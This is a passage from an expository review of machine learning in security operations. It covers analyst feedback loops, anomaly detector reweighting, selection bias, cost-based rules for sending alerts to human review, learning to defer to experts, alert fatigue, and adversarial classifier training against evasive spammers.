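- Matrix decomposition finds the main patterns of correlation among the features and tries to rebuild each user's features from them. If rⱼ is the version of user x rebuilt from the first j patterns, and e(j) is the share of all variation that those patterns explain, the score is the sum over j of |x − rⱼ| × e(j). Users whose behaviour breaks the usual correlations are hard to rebuild even with most of the patterns, and get high scores.
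- A replicator neural network squeezes the features through a narrow middle layer and expands them again. It learns to do this accurately for typical users, so a large error marks an outlier.
- A density model estimates how probable each combination of feature values is. It uses a copula, a function that joins the separate distributions of the features into one joint distribution. Users with improbable combinations are outliers.

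The three detectors' scores have very different scales. The system fits a Weibull distribution to each detector's scores, uses it to convert them into probabilities, and averages the three probabilities, so a user ranks near the top only if all three detectors give that user a high score.

Analysts can investigate k users a day, half from the top of the outlier ranking and half from the top of a ranking by the supervised model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees). They mark each user as normal or as a particular type of attack. The system adds these labels to all the earlier ones and retrains its models for the next day. The outlier ranking continues to pick out unfamiliar behaviour, while the supervised ranking picks out more of what analysts have already confirmed.

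In the twelfth and last week, with k = 200, AI2 detected 86.8% of attacks and outlier detection alone detected 7.9%. These percentages are consistent with 38 attacks that week, of which AI2 caught 33 and outlier detection 3. Outlier detection did unusually badly that week; its weekly recall at this budget ranged from 5% to 39%. Weekly recall averaged about 55% for AI2 and 22% for outlier detection. AI2 did no better than outlier detection in the first three weeks, when it had few labels, but was clearly ahead from the fourth.

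The totals for all twelve weeks are a better guide to AI2's performance than the last week's results. With k = 100, outlier detection caught 42 of 318 attacks and AI2 caught 143, 3.4 times as many but less than half of the total. When Veeramachaneni and colleagues gave AI2 28 days of older labels to start with, it caught 211. At k = 200 in the last week, an analyst would have opened about 42 cases for every real attack.

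The test has several limits. The platform's reports determined which attacks were real, and the 318 attacks are those that could be linked to individual users. Any attack that nobody reported counted as legitimate activity. Veeramachaneni and colleagues don't say who labeled the cases during the test. They call it a "deployment" in some places and a "simulation" in others, and they knew of the reported attacks when they evaluated the system, so the labels may have come from the same reports. If so, the results assume an analyst whose labels always match the reports. The false positive rate of 4.4% at 200 cases a day also implies that the test ranked only about 4,500 users a day, although the platform had hundreds of thousands.

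Veeramachaneni and colleagues state that AI2 learns to defend against unseen attacks. Its recall rose in later weeks, but they don't separate new types of attack from repeats of old ones, and they report no attacker who changed tactics in response to the system.

### Reweighting an ensemble of anomaly detectors

Feedback can also improve the anomaly detectors. *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (Das, Wong and colleagues, 2016) starts with Loda, an ensemble of M simple detectors. Each detector combines a few randomly chosen features into a single number and records in a histogram how often each value occurs. It gives events with rare values a high score. An event's overall score is the weighted sum w · z, where z is the list of its M scores and w is a list of weights.

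Loda gives every detector the same weight. Because it chooses features at random, some detectors pick up oddities unrelated to attacks. Das and colleagues' Active Anomaly Discovery shows the analyst the highest-scoring unlabeled event, then uses the verdict to adjust the detectors' weights.

Let q be the score that marks off the top 3% of events under the current weights. The method wants confirmed anomalies above this line and harmless events below it. The loss ℓ for a labelled event is

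- q − w · z if the analyst called it an anomaly but it scores below q;
- w · z − q if the analyst called it harmless but it scores q or more;
- 0 otherwise.

With A for the set of confirmed anomalies and N for the set of events the analyst called harmless, the new weights are the w that minimises

(C/|A|) Σ ℓ over A + (1/|N|) Σ ℓ over N + ‖w − u‖² + K Σ ξᵢⱼ

subject to (zᵢ − zⱼ) · w + ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every anomaly i in A and harmless event j in N.

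The first two terms penalise events on the wrong side of the line, with anomalies counting C = 100 times as much. The third keeps the weights close to u, Loda's equal weights, so that a few verdicts can't ruin a detector that already works fairly well. The last term, with K = 1,000, penalises every pair in which a harmless event outranks an anomaly, by the amount ξᵢⱼ. The method then rescales w to length 1, recalculates q and shows the analyst the next event. If the analyst has found no anomalies yet, the method treats the event at the 3% line as one, which pushes events like the harmless ones down the list.

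Suppose there are only two detectors, each with a weight of 0.71. Event A has scores of 8 and 2, and event B has 3 and 6, so A ranks higher, with a weighted total of 7.1 against 6.4. The analyst finds that A is harmless and B is an attack. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 would reverse the order, giving A 6.4 and B 6.6. They would also raise the totals of all other events that stand out on the second detector, so the analyst's next case would be more likely to resemble B.

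Unlike active learning, the method of Das and colleagues aims to show the analyst as many true anomalies as possible within a budget of usually under 100 cases. They don't measure how well the model would classify new data. In *Feedback-Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2018) explain that an analyst who works down a fixed ranked list may spend all the available time on uninteresting cases, whereas feedback can move the interesting ones up after each verdict.

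In tests on public datasets, only one of which concerned network intrusions, a program supplied perfect verdicts in place of an analyst. The method always found more anomalies than Loda alone and was consistently among the best of the methods compared. Das and colleagues also built their own version of AI2, with Loda's histograms as the outlier detectors and a simpler supervised model. It did better than their method on a sample of 2,000 records from a dataset about forests but poorly on the full dataset, which was nearly 100 times larger, because it struggled to find its first anomalies within 100 queries. Any system that must find attacks before it can learn from them has this weakness, but the result is weak evidence about the original AI2, which had more labels and different detectors.

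### Attacks that the analyst never sees

Active Anomaly Discovery only sends analysts the events at the top of its ranking, and the other methods also choose their own training examples. This produces selection bias, in which the labelled events differ systematically from the rest. For example, the linear classifier presumably rated the Mecor apps as harmless with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling never chose one and no analyst could correct the mistake. In the design of Miller and colleagues, unreviewed files also enter the training data as harmless, so an overlooked attack can train the next model to classify similar attacks as harmless.

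Selection bias also distorts measurements. Suppose analysts at the organisation with a million events and 100 attacks a day investigate 200 events, 60 of which are attacks. Their verdicts give the correct precision, 30%, but don't reveal the other 40 attacks, so a team that counted only confirmed attacks would conclude that its detector caught every attack.

Random samples of the remaining events can reveal the gap, but attacks are so rare that a simple random sample would find very few. If the team investigated 50 more events a day, picked at random from the other 999,800, it would find one of the missed attacks about every 500 days. Stratified sampling is more efficient. The team groups events by score and takes a random sample from each group, with more from the groups where attacks are likelier. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed attacks are among the 3,000 events that scored just below the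 cut-off. A random 50 of those would contain an attack every other day on average. Each sampled event represents 60 events in its group, so the team's estimate would average the correct 30 missed attacks a day. The team can also weight events this way in training, so that the model is not trained as if the suspicious events that analysts reviewed were typical. The ten attacks with lower scores would remain very hard to count.

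Google's system for blocking harmful advertisements works this way. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes its live use against adversaries who advertised counterfeit goods, phishing sites and malware. High-precision models block or allow most advertisements automatically, and the system may send an advertisement to trained experts if the models cannot decide with high confidence. A trial with cheaper, crowd-sourced reviewers did not produce good enough labels.

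Google needed these experts to catch difficult cases, supply training data, notice new trends and measure the system's accuracy, and each purpose called for a different selection of advertisements. It sorted advertisements by language and then into new ones, recently blocked ones and all others. It then divided each category into bins by the probability that an advertisement was harmful, as estimated by a model that combined the scores of all the other models. The experts reviewed some advertisements from every bin. The middle bins supplied uncertain cases for training, and the high bins of advertisements still running contained harmful ones that the automatic models had missed.

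Within a bin, the system favours advertisements that many people see. It divides each advertisement's number of views by a random number between 0 and 1 and selects the k highest results. It then weights each selected advertisement by its number of views or by the result in place k + 1, whichever is larger. A very popular advertisement is almost certain to be chosen and is weighted by its own number of views. A rarely viewed one is seldom chosen, but its weight is then larger than its number of views, to make up for similar ones that the experts did not review. This weighting lets Google remove the sampling bias when it calculates precision and recall.

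Compared with drawing a separate sample for each purpose, the design increased the effective impact of the experts' work by 50% and produced unbiased measurements about ten times faster. For new types of harmful advertisement, a few dozen labels chosen by uncertainty sampling were often enough to train a model. More senior experts regularly checked the reviewers' decisions.

Sculley and colleagues rescaled their precision and recall figures to protect sensitive data, so nobody outside Google can tell how many harmful advertisements got through. Miller and colleagues also criticized the paper for omitting the number of reviewers and the benefit of adding more. Still, the Google study is the only one of these with both real reviewers and attackers who could respond to the system. Its results show that a company can run such a loop on a very large scale, but not how much worse the system would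 have done against the same advertisers without the loop.

### Whether labels arrive in time

An attacker may have moved on by the time an analyst labels the attack. Miller and colleagues measured how much this delay reduces detection. They trained detectors without reviewers and varied how soon each file's correct label became available, keeping the false positive rate at 1%.

| When correct labels became available | Recall |
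|---|---|
| No correct labels added to the antivirus results of the time | 76% |
| Four weeks after a file first appeared | 80% |
| One week after | 84% |
| Immediately, which is impossible in practice | 92% |

Labels that arrived after a week delivered half of the possible gain, and those that arrived after four weeks delivered a quarter. These are upper limits for what more frequent antivirus scans could achieve, since antivirus products may take longer than four weeks to recognise a file. Many researchers train on labels that would not have been available until months later, which can inflate their results. Miller and colleagues found that this practice raised measured recall from 72% to 91% at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

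In the Android study, a month's labels could help only with the next month's apps. Even so, they cut the share of malware that the detector missed from 38% to 14% with the simplest method and to 9% with the best. Malware families last for months, so a label for one member helps the model recognise others in the same family. Very frequent retraining is less important, as Miller and colleagues found that the benefit of retraining more often began to diminish at around two weeks.

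For attacks that need an even faster response, Google lets its experts write rules by hand, which can be in use within minutes of the discovery of a new type of harmful advertisement. Sculley and colleagues found these rules surprisingly precise, although the rules account for less than 4% of the system's overall impact. The system monitors them and removes any that stop working.

The objection is strongest for rare, targeted intrusions. An investigation can take weeks, as at the Illinois centre, and the next intruder may use a completely different method. Most of the measured gains come from malware and fraud, where attackers reuse the same methods on a large scale. Chen and colleagues also warn that someone could submit apps designed to attract analysts' attention and gradually shift what the detector accepts.

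## Choosing which alerts a person decides

An analyst's verdict on an event can train the model, decide what happens to the event, or do both, but the two uses call for different events. For training, the analyst should see events whose labels will improve the model, so uncertainty sampling favours scores near 0.5. For deciding what happens to events, the analyst should see those where a verdict prevents enough harm to justify the effort of review. When missed attacks do far more harm than false blocks, most of those events have scores well below 0.5.

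### When a review is worth its cost

A security system can pass an event, block it or send it to an analyst. Let p be the probability that the event is an attack, M the cost of a missed attack, F the cost of a false block and c the cost of a review. Passing the event costs pM on average, blocking it costs (1 − p)F, and a review by an analyst who never makes mistakes costs c. The review is the cheapest choice if it costs less than both alternatives, which means

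c/M < p < 1 − c/F.

Suppose a false block costs F = 10, a missed attack costs M = 1,000 and a review costs 2. The analyst should then review events with an attack probability between 0.002 and 0.8, while the system passes everything below that range and blocks everything above it. Without an analyst, the system should switch from passing to blocking at an attack probability of F/(F + M), or about 0.01.

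Real analysts make mistakes. If an analyst misses a share m of attacks but never blocks a harmless event, a review costs c + mpM on average, and the range becomes

c/((1 − m)M) < p < (F − c)/(F + mM).

An analyst who misses 10% of attacks should therefore see only events between about 0.0022 and 0.073. Above that, blocking is cheaper.

| Attack probability | Pass | Block | Review by a perfect analyst | Review by an analyst who misses 10% |
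|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 9.99 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 9.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 5 | 2 | 52 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 1 | 2 | 92 |

The upper limit falls so far because this analyst's "harmless" verdict is weak evidence about a suspicious event. If the analyst calls an event with p = 0.5 harmless, the chance of an attack is still 0.05/0.55, or 9%, which is high enough that blocking has a lower expected loss than passing. The system should block the event whatever the analyst concludes, so the review is wasted. With these losses, an analyst who missed 80% of attacks would not be worth consulting about any event.

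These limits assume that a false block does little harm. If a false block caused a loss of 1,000, perhaps because it shut down a working server, the same analyst should see events with probabilities up to about 0.91. That helps explain why operations centres investigate their most suspicious alerts instead of acting on them automatically.

The lower limit rules out many more events. If p is 0.01%, the share of alerts that Yang and colleagues could link to successful compromises, the expected cost of passing an alert is 0.1 in this example. At that p, a review is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs more than 10,000 times as much as a review. Alerts therefore have to go through some automatic selection before they reach the analyst.

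If the range still contains more events than the analyst budget allows, the team should choose the ones where a review saves the most. For the analyst who misses 10%, a review saves 6.9 at p = 0.01 but only 2.5 at p = 0.005 or p = 0.05. A queue sorted by score would put the 0.05 events on top. The rule also takes p as given, but an attacker who knew the limits could aim below them. That is a reason to choose some inspections at random, as in the inspection game.

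### Learning to defer

An analyst's error rate varies with the kind of event, so the review rule needs a separate estimate for each kind. The older approach, rejection learning, does not account for this variation. A model declines to decide whenever its confidence is too low, and each refusal carries a fixed penalty. C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the model's training accounts for the person who receives the deferred cases. In one example, a model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty.

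Let s be 1 if a case goes to the person and 0 if the model decides it. Training minimises the total over all cases of

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (person's loss).

Rejection learning replaces the person's loss with a constant. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for someone who is always right. They describe two ways to build a system that can defer to a person. One places two thresholds on an existing model's score, which has the same form as the review rule. The other trains a neural network to produce both a prediction and a probability of deferring. Because that probability can depend on the case, the network can learn which kinds of case the person handles badly.

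Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that training with the loss used by Madras and colleagues need not lead to the best decisions, and proposed a different one. If all errors cost the same and reviews are free, the best policy is to defer a case when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. Their method adds one more output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. For a training example with correct label y, the loss is

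−log q(y) − [expert was right] × log q(defer),

where the outputs q are positive numbers that add up to 1, and the bracket equals 1 if the expert judged that example correctly and 0 otherwise. So every example pushes up the output for the correct label, and examples that the expert got right also push up the "defer" output.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of being an attack, and analysts judge events like it correctly 90% of the time. Under Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the ideal outputs are 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 for "attack", 0.3/1.9 = 0.16 for "harmless" and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for "defer". "Defer" is the largest, so the event goes to an analyst. They proved that this loss is consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model it leads to the best decision on every case. They also give a version for when some outcomes are worse than others, which security needs.

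A simpler method trains a classifier, separately estimates how often the expert is right, and sends each case to whichever is more likely to be correct. Mozannar and Sontag argue that joint training does better because a model of limited capacity can ignore the cases that the expert will handle. On simulated data with two groups of cases, one of which the expert could judge very well, joint training beat the separate method by 6.4 percentage points on average. It did so only when the classifier's training left out the examples that the expert got right, and it matched the separate method under two other settings. On an image task with 2,000 training examples, joint training reached 70% accuracy and the separate method 62%, but on a hate speech task they were almost equal.

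Most of the experts in these tests were simulated. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) cites a 2023 finding that training with the 2020 loss can fail to find an error-free division of labour between model and expert, even when the model can represent one, and analyses alternative losses.

Joint training also has a practical drawback, because a classifier that has learned to leave certain cases to people will do badly on those cases if the people are unavailable. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, consider joint training unsuitable for real applications for this reason. Analysts take holidays, and an intruder can deliberately make them unavailable by flooding them with alerts.

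### Sharing cases among a team

Most research on learning to defer also ignores workload. If one analyst were better than the model and all colleagues on every kind of case, the standard rule would send that analyst every case. Assigning cases one at a time can also reduce the number of correct verdicts. Suppose Ana judges case 1 correctly with probability 0.95 and case 2 with probability 0.90, while Ben's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60, and each has time for one case. Giving case 1 to Ana, who is better at it, leaves Ben with case 2, for an expected 1.55 correct verdicts. Giving case 1 to Ben and case 2 to Ana yields 1.80.

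Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud detection company, have tested such assignment methods. Because there was no large public record of analysts' decisions, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, simulated 50 fraud analysts who accept or reject applications for bank accounts. The one million applications are also synthetic, generated from anonymised real ones. Each analyst's chance of error on an application depends on the application's features and, in varying degrees, on the score that a fraud model gave it. Some analysts rely heavily on the model's score, and others are more likely to wrongly reject older customers. Analysts have limited capacity for each batch of applications, and in some scenarios half of them are absent.

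Their simplest method resembles the review rule. It declines the 5% of applications with the highest scores, randomly assigns the next highest to analysts until they reach capacity, and accepts the rest. Two more elaborate methods predict each analyst's errors, then assign applications either one by one or by finding the best assignment for the whole batch. Alves and colleagues counted a missed fraud as equal to about 19 wrongly declined applications. The weighted error total was 918 for the model alone, about 750 for the simple method, and about 780 for both elaborate methods.

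They suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate how often each analyst would miss one. Predicting errors did help when all the analysts were of a type that is easier to model. With a team that relied heavily on the model's score, assigning whole batches cut the cost from 815 to 783 when half of the applications went to people. With a mixed team, sending people half of the applications instead of a fifth hardly changed the cost, even though the totals left out the analysts' time.

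The 2024 study simulated a smaller team of nine analysts, with about 2,900 past verdicts from each. Its system, DeCCaF, trains one model on the whole team's verdicts and needs only one analyst's verdict per application, which is all that most companies have. For each new batch, it estimates how likely the classifier and each analyst are to be right, weighs errors by their cost, and searches for the best assignment within everyone's workload limits. At the standard cost ratio and the smaller of two alert volumes, the cost of errors per 100 alerts was 4.58 for the classifier alone, 4.0 for random assignment and 3.4 for DeCCaF. Across six scenarios, DeCCaF's costs were on average 8.4% lower than those of the methods it was compared with. It was significantly better than an earlier deferral method in five of the six.

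Predicting analysts' errors did help here, but the analysts were simulated, with errors that follow a formula, and real analysts' mistakes may be harder to predict. Alves and colleagues also warn that such a system could give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured performance would then suffer. They propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide data for retraining as people's habits change.

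Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that a deferral system can learn well with far fewer expert verdicts during training. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses a language model as the automated decision-maker and lets the cost of deferring vary with the experts' workload. In the review rule, this means raising c as the queue grows. If c rose from 2 to 5, a perfect analyst in the earlier example should see events between 0.005 and 0.5 instead of between 0.002 and 0.8.

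### Events unlike the training data

All these methods rely on the model's probabilities, which become unreliable as attacks change. A new kind of malware may get a score of 0.0005, and the review rule would let it through without human review. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes checking whether each new file fits the training data for the predicted class. This method, conformal evaluation, uses statistics from conformal prediction, a technique for making predictions with a guaranteed error rate.

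The method uses a measure of how poorly a file fits a class, called nonconformity, such as the file's distance from the centre of the class or, for a linear classifier, its closeness to the boundary between the classes. If the classifier predicts that a file is harmless, the file's credibility is the share of known harmless files that fit the class as badly or worse. For example, if only 20 of 2,000 known harmless files do, the credibility is 0.01. Each class has a credibility threshold. If the threshold for the harmless class is 0.05, this file falls below it, so the system rejects the prediction and sets the file aside for an analyst.

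Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, found that the original Transcend had to retrain the classifier once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on their data. The original tests had also combined two different datasets, which made the change between training and test data unusually easy to spot. Their new versions hold back parts of the training data for comparison, and the fastest needed 11.5 hours of processor time.

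They trained a linear classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it, without updates, on apps from the next four years. They chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score on the predictions they kept, while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration apps.

| Predictions | Average F1 score over four years |
|---|---|
| All, with no rejection | 0.44 to 0.48 |
| Kept, using the classifier's output probabilities | 0.39 to 0.53 |
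| Kept, using credibility | 0.76 to 0.95 |

The ranges cover three versions of the method. Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. The advantage over ordinary probabilities suggests that, once attacks have changed, a model's own confidence is a poor guide to which cases the review rule should send to a person.

For two of the versions, rejected predictions had an F1 score of zero, so the classifier would have missed every malicious app among them. Barbero and colleagues infer that all the rejected predictions would have been wrong, but F1 ignores harmless apps that the classifier judged correctly, so some rejections may have wasted analysts' time. The method rejected about 26 apps a day, fewer than the 80 daily reviews that Miller and colleagues studied, but the dataset contained only about 140 apps a day. A large app store would need far more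 reviewers.

A rejected prediction can go to an automated test instead of a person. Barbero and colleagues suggest that a website looking for fake accounts could give uncertain cases a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that is easy for humans, and demand proof of identity only where the prediction is reliable. Such a test takes little effort, which lowers c and makes it worth using on many more cases than an analyst could review.

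Conformal evaluation can still miss an attacker who resembles harmless users closely enough. With the linear classifier, nonconformity depends only on how close a sample is to the boundary, so malware that falls far on the harmless side gets high credibility and passes. A different nonconformity measure might catch it.

### Analyst error and alert fatigue

The review rule treats an analyst's error rate as constant, but that rate probably rises with workload. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines alert fatigue as the point when at least one of three quantities exceeds what the organisation tolerates: the share of alerts that nobody decides, the rate at which harmless alerts are judged malicious, or the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of their shift. Without automatic selection,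 the share of undecided alerts alone would meet this definition, because at Erbacher's rate the nine staff of the Illinois centre could review at most 3.6% of a day's alerts in an eight-hour shift.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 for *99% False Positives*. Ndichu and colleagues cite the study for analysts' impression that their decisions get worse when false alarms continue for a long time, and for how they cope, such as by suppressing whole categories of alerts or trusting the severity level that a tool assigns. Analysts who do this in effect let the tool decide, though no one has worked out which alerts it can be trusted with. An attacker can exploit the resulting blind spots. These findings are analysts' own accounts, so they can't show how quickly accuracy falls.

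There is little evidence on the errors analysts actually make. In a field study by Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), 12 people who work in operations centres judged real alarms. They decided correctly 83% of the time but rarely gave a correct justification. A correct decision is enough, even for the wrong reason, when the analyst only has to judge the alarm, but a wrong reason could mislead a system that learns from analysts' explanations or turns them into rules.

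If a 17% error rate applied equally to attacks and harmless events, a review in the earlier example would cost 2 + 170p + 1.7(1 − p), and the analyst should see only events whose probability of being an attack, p, is between about 0.0044 and 0.035. The 17% estimate comes from only 12 participants, so the true rate is quite uncertain, and it will differ between kinds of alert.

Fatigue can also make each additional review reduce the accuracy of the others. Suppose an analyst who misses 10% of attacks reviews 100 events with p = 0.01, while the system passes 50 others with p = 0.005. The reviews cost 300 and the passed events 250, a total of 550. Reviewing one of the 50 would cost 2.5 and passing it costs 5, so each looks worth reviewing. But if the additional work raises the analyst's miss rate to 20% on all 150 events, the total is still 550, so the 50 additional reviews gain nothing. We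 don't know how steeply error rates rise with workload, so a team would have to measure its own, for instance by mixing events with known answers into the queue.

People also disagree about what matters. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews in which managers and analysts at security operations centres held conflicting views, which the researchers considered a risk to the centres' effectiveness. The review rule needs agreed values for M, F and c, but a manager who worries about a breach may well choose different values from an analyst who answers complaints about blocked accounts.

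Some recent tools try to make each review more accurate. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistant that learns from earlier investigations which background information to show for an alert. In a test with 13 people, the assistant raised accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per alert by 24%. But the participants were not security analysts, and the assistant had learned from simulated analysts. Experienced analysts, who already know where to look, might gain less.

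Microsoft has tested on real customers whether the order of a queue changes what analysts do. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (2026) describes a system in Microsoft's Defender security product that ranks incidents with a method adapted from search engines. In a review covering 1,000 organisations, experts confirmed 92.8% of the system's top-ten choices. After launch, analysts opened the details of alerts 17.5% more often than when they saw incidents sorted by severity. They evidently followed the new ranking, but the reported results don't include how many attacks they caught, so it is unclear whether they decided alerts more accurately.

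## The evasion game between a classifier and a semi-aggressive attacker

A defender can use random inspections against a semi-aggressive attacker who stays below the review rule's limits. The defender can also train the detector to anticipate how the attacker will respond. The simplest games that model this response have a single attacker, or a group that acts as one, whose goals and costs the defender knows.

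### A spammer and a threshold

Suppose an email provider blocks every message with a spam score at or above a threshold, and a spammer's message scores 6. The spammer gains V for each message delivered. Each point he removes from the score costs him c, perhaps because the reworded message sells less. If V/c = 2, he will remove up to two points, because removing more would cost more than the delivery is worth.

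With a threshold of 6, the attacker only has to lower the message's score to just below 6, which costs almost nothing. With a threshold of 5, evasion costs him a little over c, and he still makes a profit. With a threshold of 4, he would have to remove slightly more than two points, which would cost more than he gains, so he leaves the message alone and the filter blocks it.

The lower threshold also blocks more legitimate mail. Suppose the false positive rate is 0.5% at a threshold of 6 and 5% at a threshold of 4, and the provider receives 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones a day.

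| Threshold | What the spammer does | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Sends the message unchanged | 1,000 | 0 |
| 6 | Cuts the score to just below 6 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 4 | Sends the message unchanged | 0 | 50 |

If the provider tested the threshold of 6 on old spam, it would measure a recall of 100%. But once the spammer responds, that filter is worse than no filter. The same is true of every threshold between 4 and 6, so the choice is between 4 and no filter. The threshold of 4 is better as long as blocking a legitimate message does less than 20 times as much harm as delivering a spam message.

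A provider can also err by assuming too strong an attacker. Suppose the spammer can lower a message's score by only half a point, so that a threshold of 5.5 would stop him. If the false positive rate rises by the same factor for each point the provider takes off the threshold, it would be about 0.9% at 5.5. A provider that chose 4 would block 50 legitimate messages a day instead of 9 and catch no more spam.

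### Putting the attacker's reply into training

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that minimise the total loss on past examples, plus a penalty for large weights. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's score f(x) for an example x gets further onto the wrong side. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, write the game's version as

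Σ loss on harmless xᵢ + Σ loss on O(w, xᵢ) for malicious xᵢ + penalty on w.

O(w, xᵢ) is the example the attacker would send instead of xᵢ when facing a classifier with weights w. This total is called the adversarial risk. In the threshold example, O turns a message that scores 6 into one just below 6 if the threshold is 6, and leaves it unchanged if the threshold is 4. The problem is hard to solve because every change to the classifier also changes the data. Most models in this field differ in how they describe O.

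Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues published one of the earliest versions in 2004. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues describe it as a game in which each side makes one move. The attacker works out the best way to disguise each malicious example, assuming that the classifier does not expect it. The classifier then assumes that the attacker has done exactly this. For an example x′, it picks the label ŷ with the highest value of

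Σ over y of P(y | x′) × U(ŷ, y),

where U(ŷ, y) is what the classifier gains by giving the label ŷ to an example whose true class is y. The probability P takes the attacker's disguises into account. If all the spam has moved to just below 6, for instance, a message with that score is now very likely to be spam, and the filter blocks it.

The game ends without the attacker responding to the improved classifier, as Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*. A spammer who found out about the new rule could lower his score a little more.

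### Training for the worst case

Another approach assumes that the attacker wants to harm the classifier as much as possible. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning one side's loss is the other's gain. The defender's best choice is then the minimax strategy, which minimises the largest possible loss.

Globerson and Roweis used this idea in 2006 for an attacker who deletes features, such as telltale words. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. With yᵢ = 1 for malicious examples and −1 for harmless ones, training minimises

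½‖w‖² + C Σ max over deletions of max(0, 1 − yᵢ w · xᵢ′),

where xᵢ′ is the example after the attacker has set up to K of its features to zero, and C sets the weight of errors relative to the penalty. The inner expression, called the hinge loss, is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and grows steadily otherwise.

This training spreads the weight over many features. Suppose a spam message contains three suspicious words, and its score is the sum of their weights. One filter gives the words weights of 5, 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives each a weight of 2, so both score the message 6. If the spammer deletes the most heavily weighted word, the score falls to 1 under the first filter and 4 under the second. If the filters block messages that score 4 or more, only the second still blocks this one.

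In their 2012 paper, Zhou and colleagues let the attacker move malicious examples instead of deleting features. Their support vector machine minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ over malicious examples of max over δᵢ of max(0, 1 − (w · (xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) + C Σ over harmless examples of max(0, 1 + w · xᵢ + b),

where δᵢ is the change to example i and b is a constant that shifts the boundary. A free-range attacker may move each feature j anywhere within a share of its full range:

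C_f (lowest valueⱼ − xᵢⱼ) ≤ δᵢⱼ ≤ C_f (highest valueⱼ − xᵢⱼ).

C_f = 0 means no attack, and C_f = 1 lets the attacker choose any valid value. A restrained attacker moves each feature towards a harmless target t, such as the average harmless example, and can cover at most this share of the distance:

C_ξ (1 − C_δ |tⱼ − xᵢⱼ| / (|xᵢⱼ| + |tⱼ|)).

The model limits long moves more strictly because they do more damage to the attack. Suppose a feature has a value of 8, its target is 2, C_ξ is 1 and C_δ is 0.5. The attacker can then cover at most 1 − 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.7 of the distance to the target, so he can lower the value by 4.2, to 3.8. With C_δ = 1, he can lower it only to 5.6. The attacker is therefore weaker when C_δ is higher and stronger when C_ξ is higher.

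For any fixed w, finding the worst change is a linear problem. Zhou and colleagues replace it with its dual, which has the same optimal value, and this turns the whole task into a single convex problem that standard software can solve.

They tested the method on 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam, and on 350,000 web pages. To simulate attacks, they moved each malicious test example part of the way towards a randomly chosen harmless one. The table gives the accuracy for different fractions of that distance.

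| Data and classifier | No attack | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, ordinary | 88.1% | 80.9% | 74.2% | 68.0% |
| Emails, free-range (C_f = 0.5) | 87.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| Emails, restrained (C_δ = 0.5) | 87.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
| Web pages, ordinary | 87.4% | 76.9% | 64.4% | 53.4% |
| Web pages, free-range (C_f = 0.5) | 68.4% | 64.9% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| Web pages, restrained (C_ξ = 0.5) | 85.5% | 83.3% | 77.2% | 64.1% |

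On the emails, both methods lost about one point of accuracy without an attack and gained about 12 under the strongest attack shown. On the web pages, where the two classes lie closer together, the free-range method lost 19 points without an attack. With C_f = 0.9, its accuracy was 60.6% whatever the attacker did, which suggests it gave every page the same label. Assuming too strong an attacker is the same mistake as setting the threshold at 4 against a spammer who can remove only half a point.

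The restrained method was much safer, but Zhou and colleagues overstate the result when they say it loses no accuracy on web pages without an attack. That holds for the mildest settings, but accuracy fell by about two points at C_ξ = 0.5 and five points at C_ξ = 0.9. They also report only accuracy, on data where spam is far more common than attacks are in most security logs, so the results don't show whether the stronger filters would flag too many harmless events for analysts to review.

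### Who moves first

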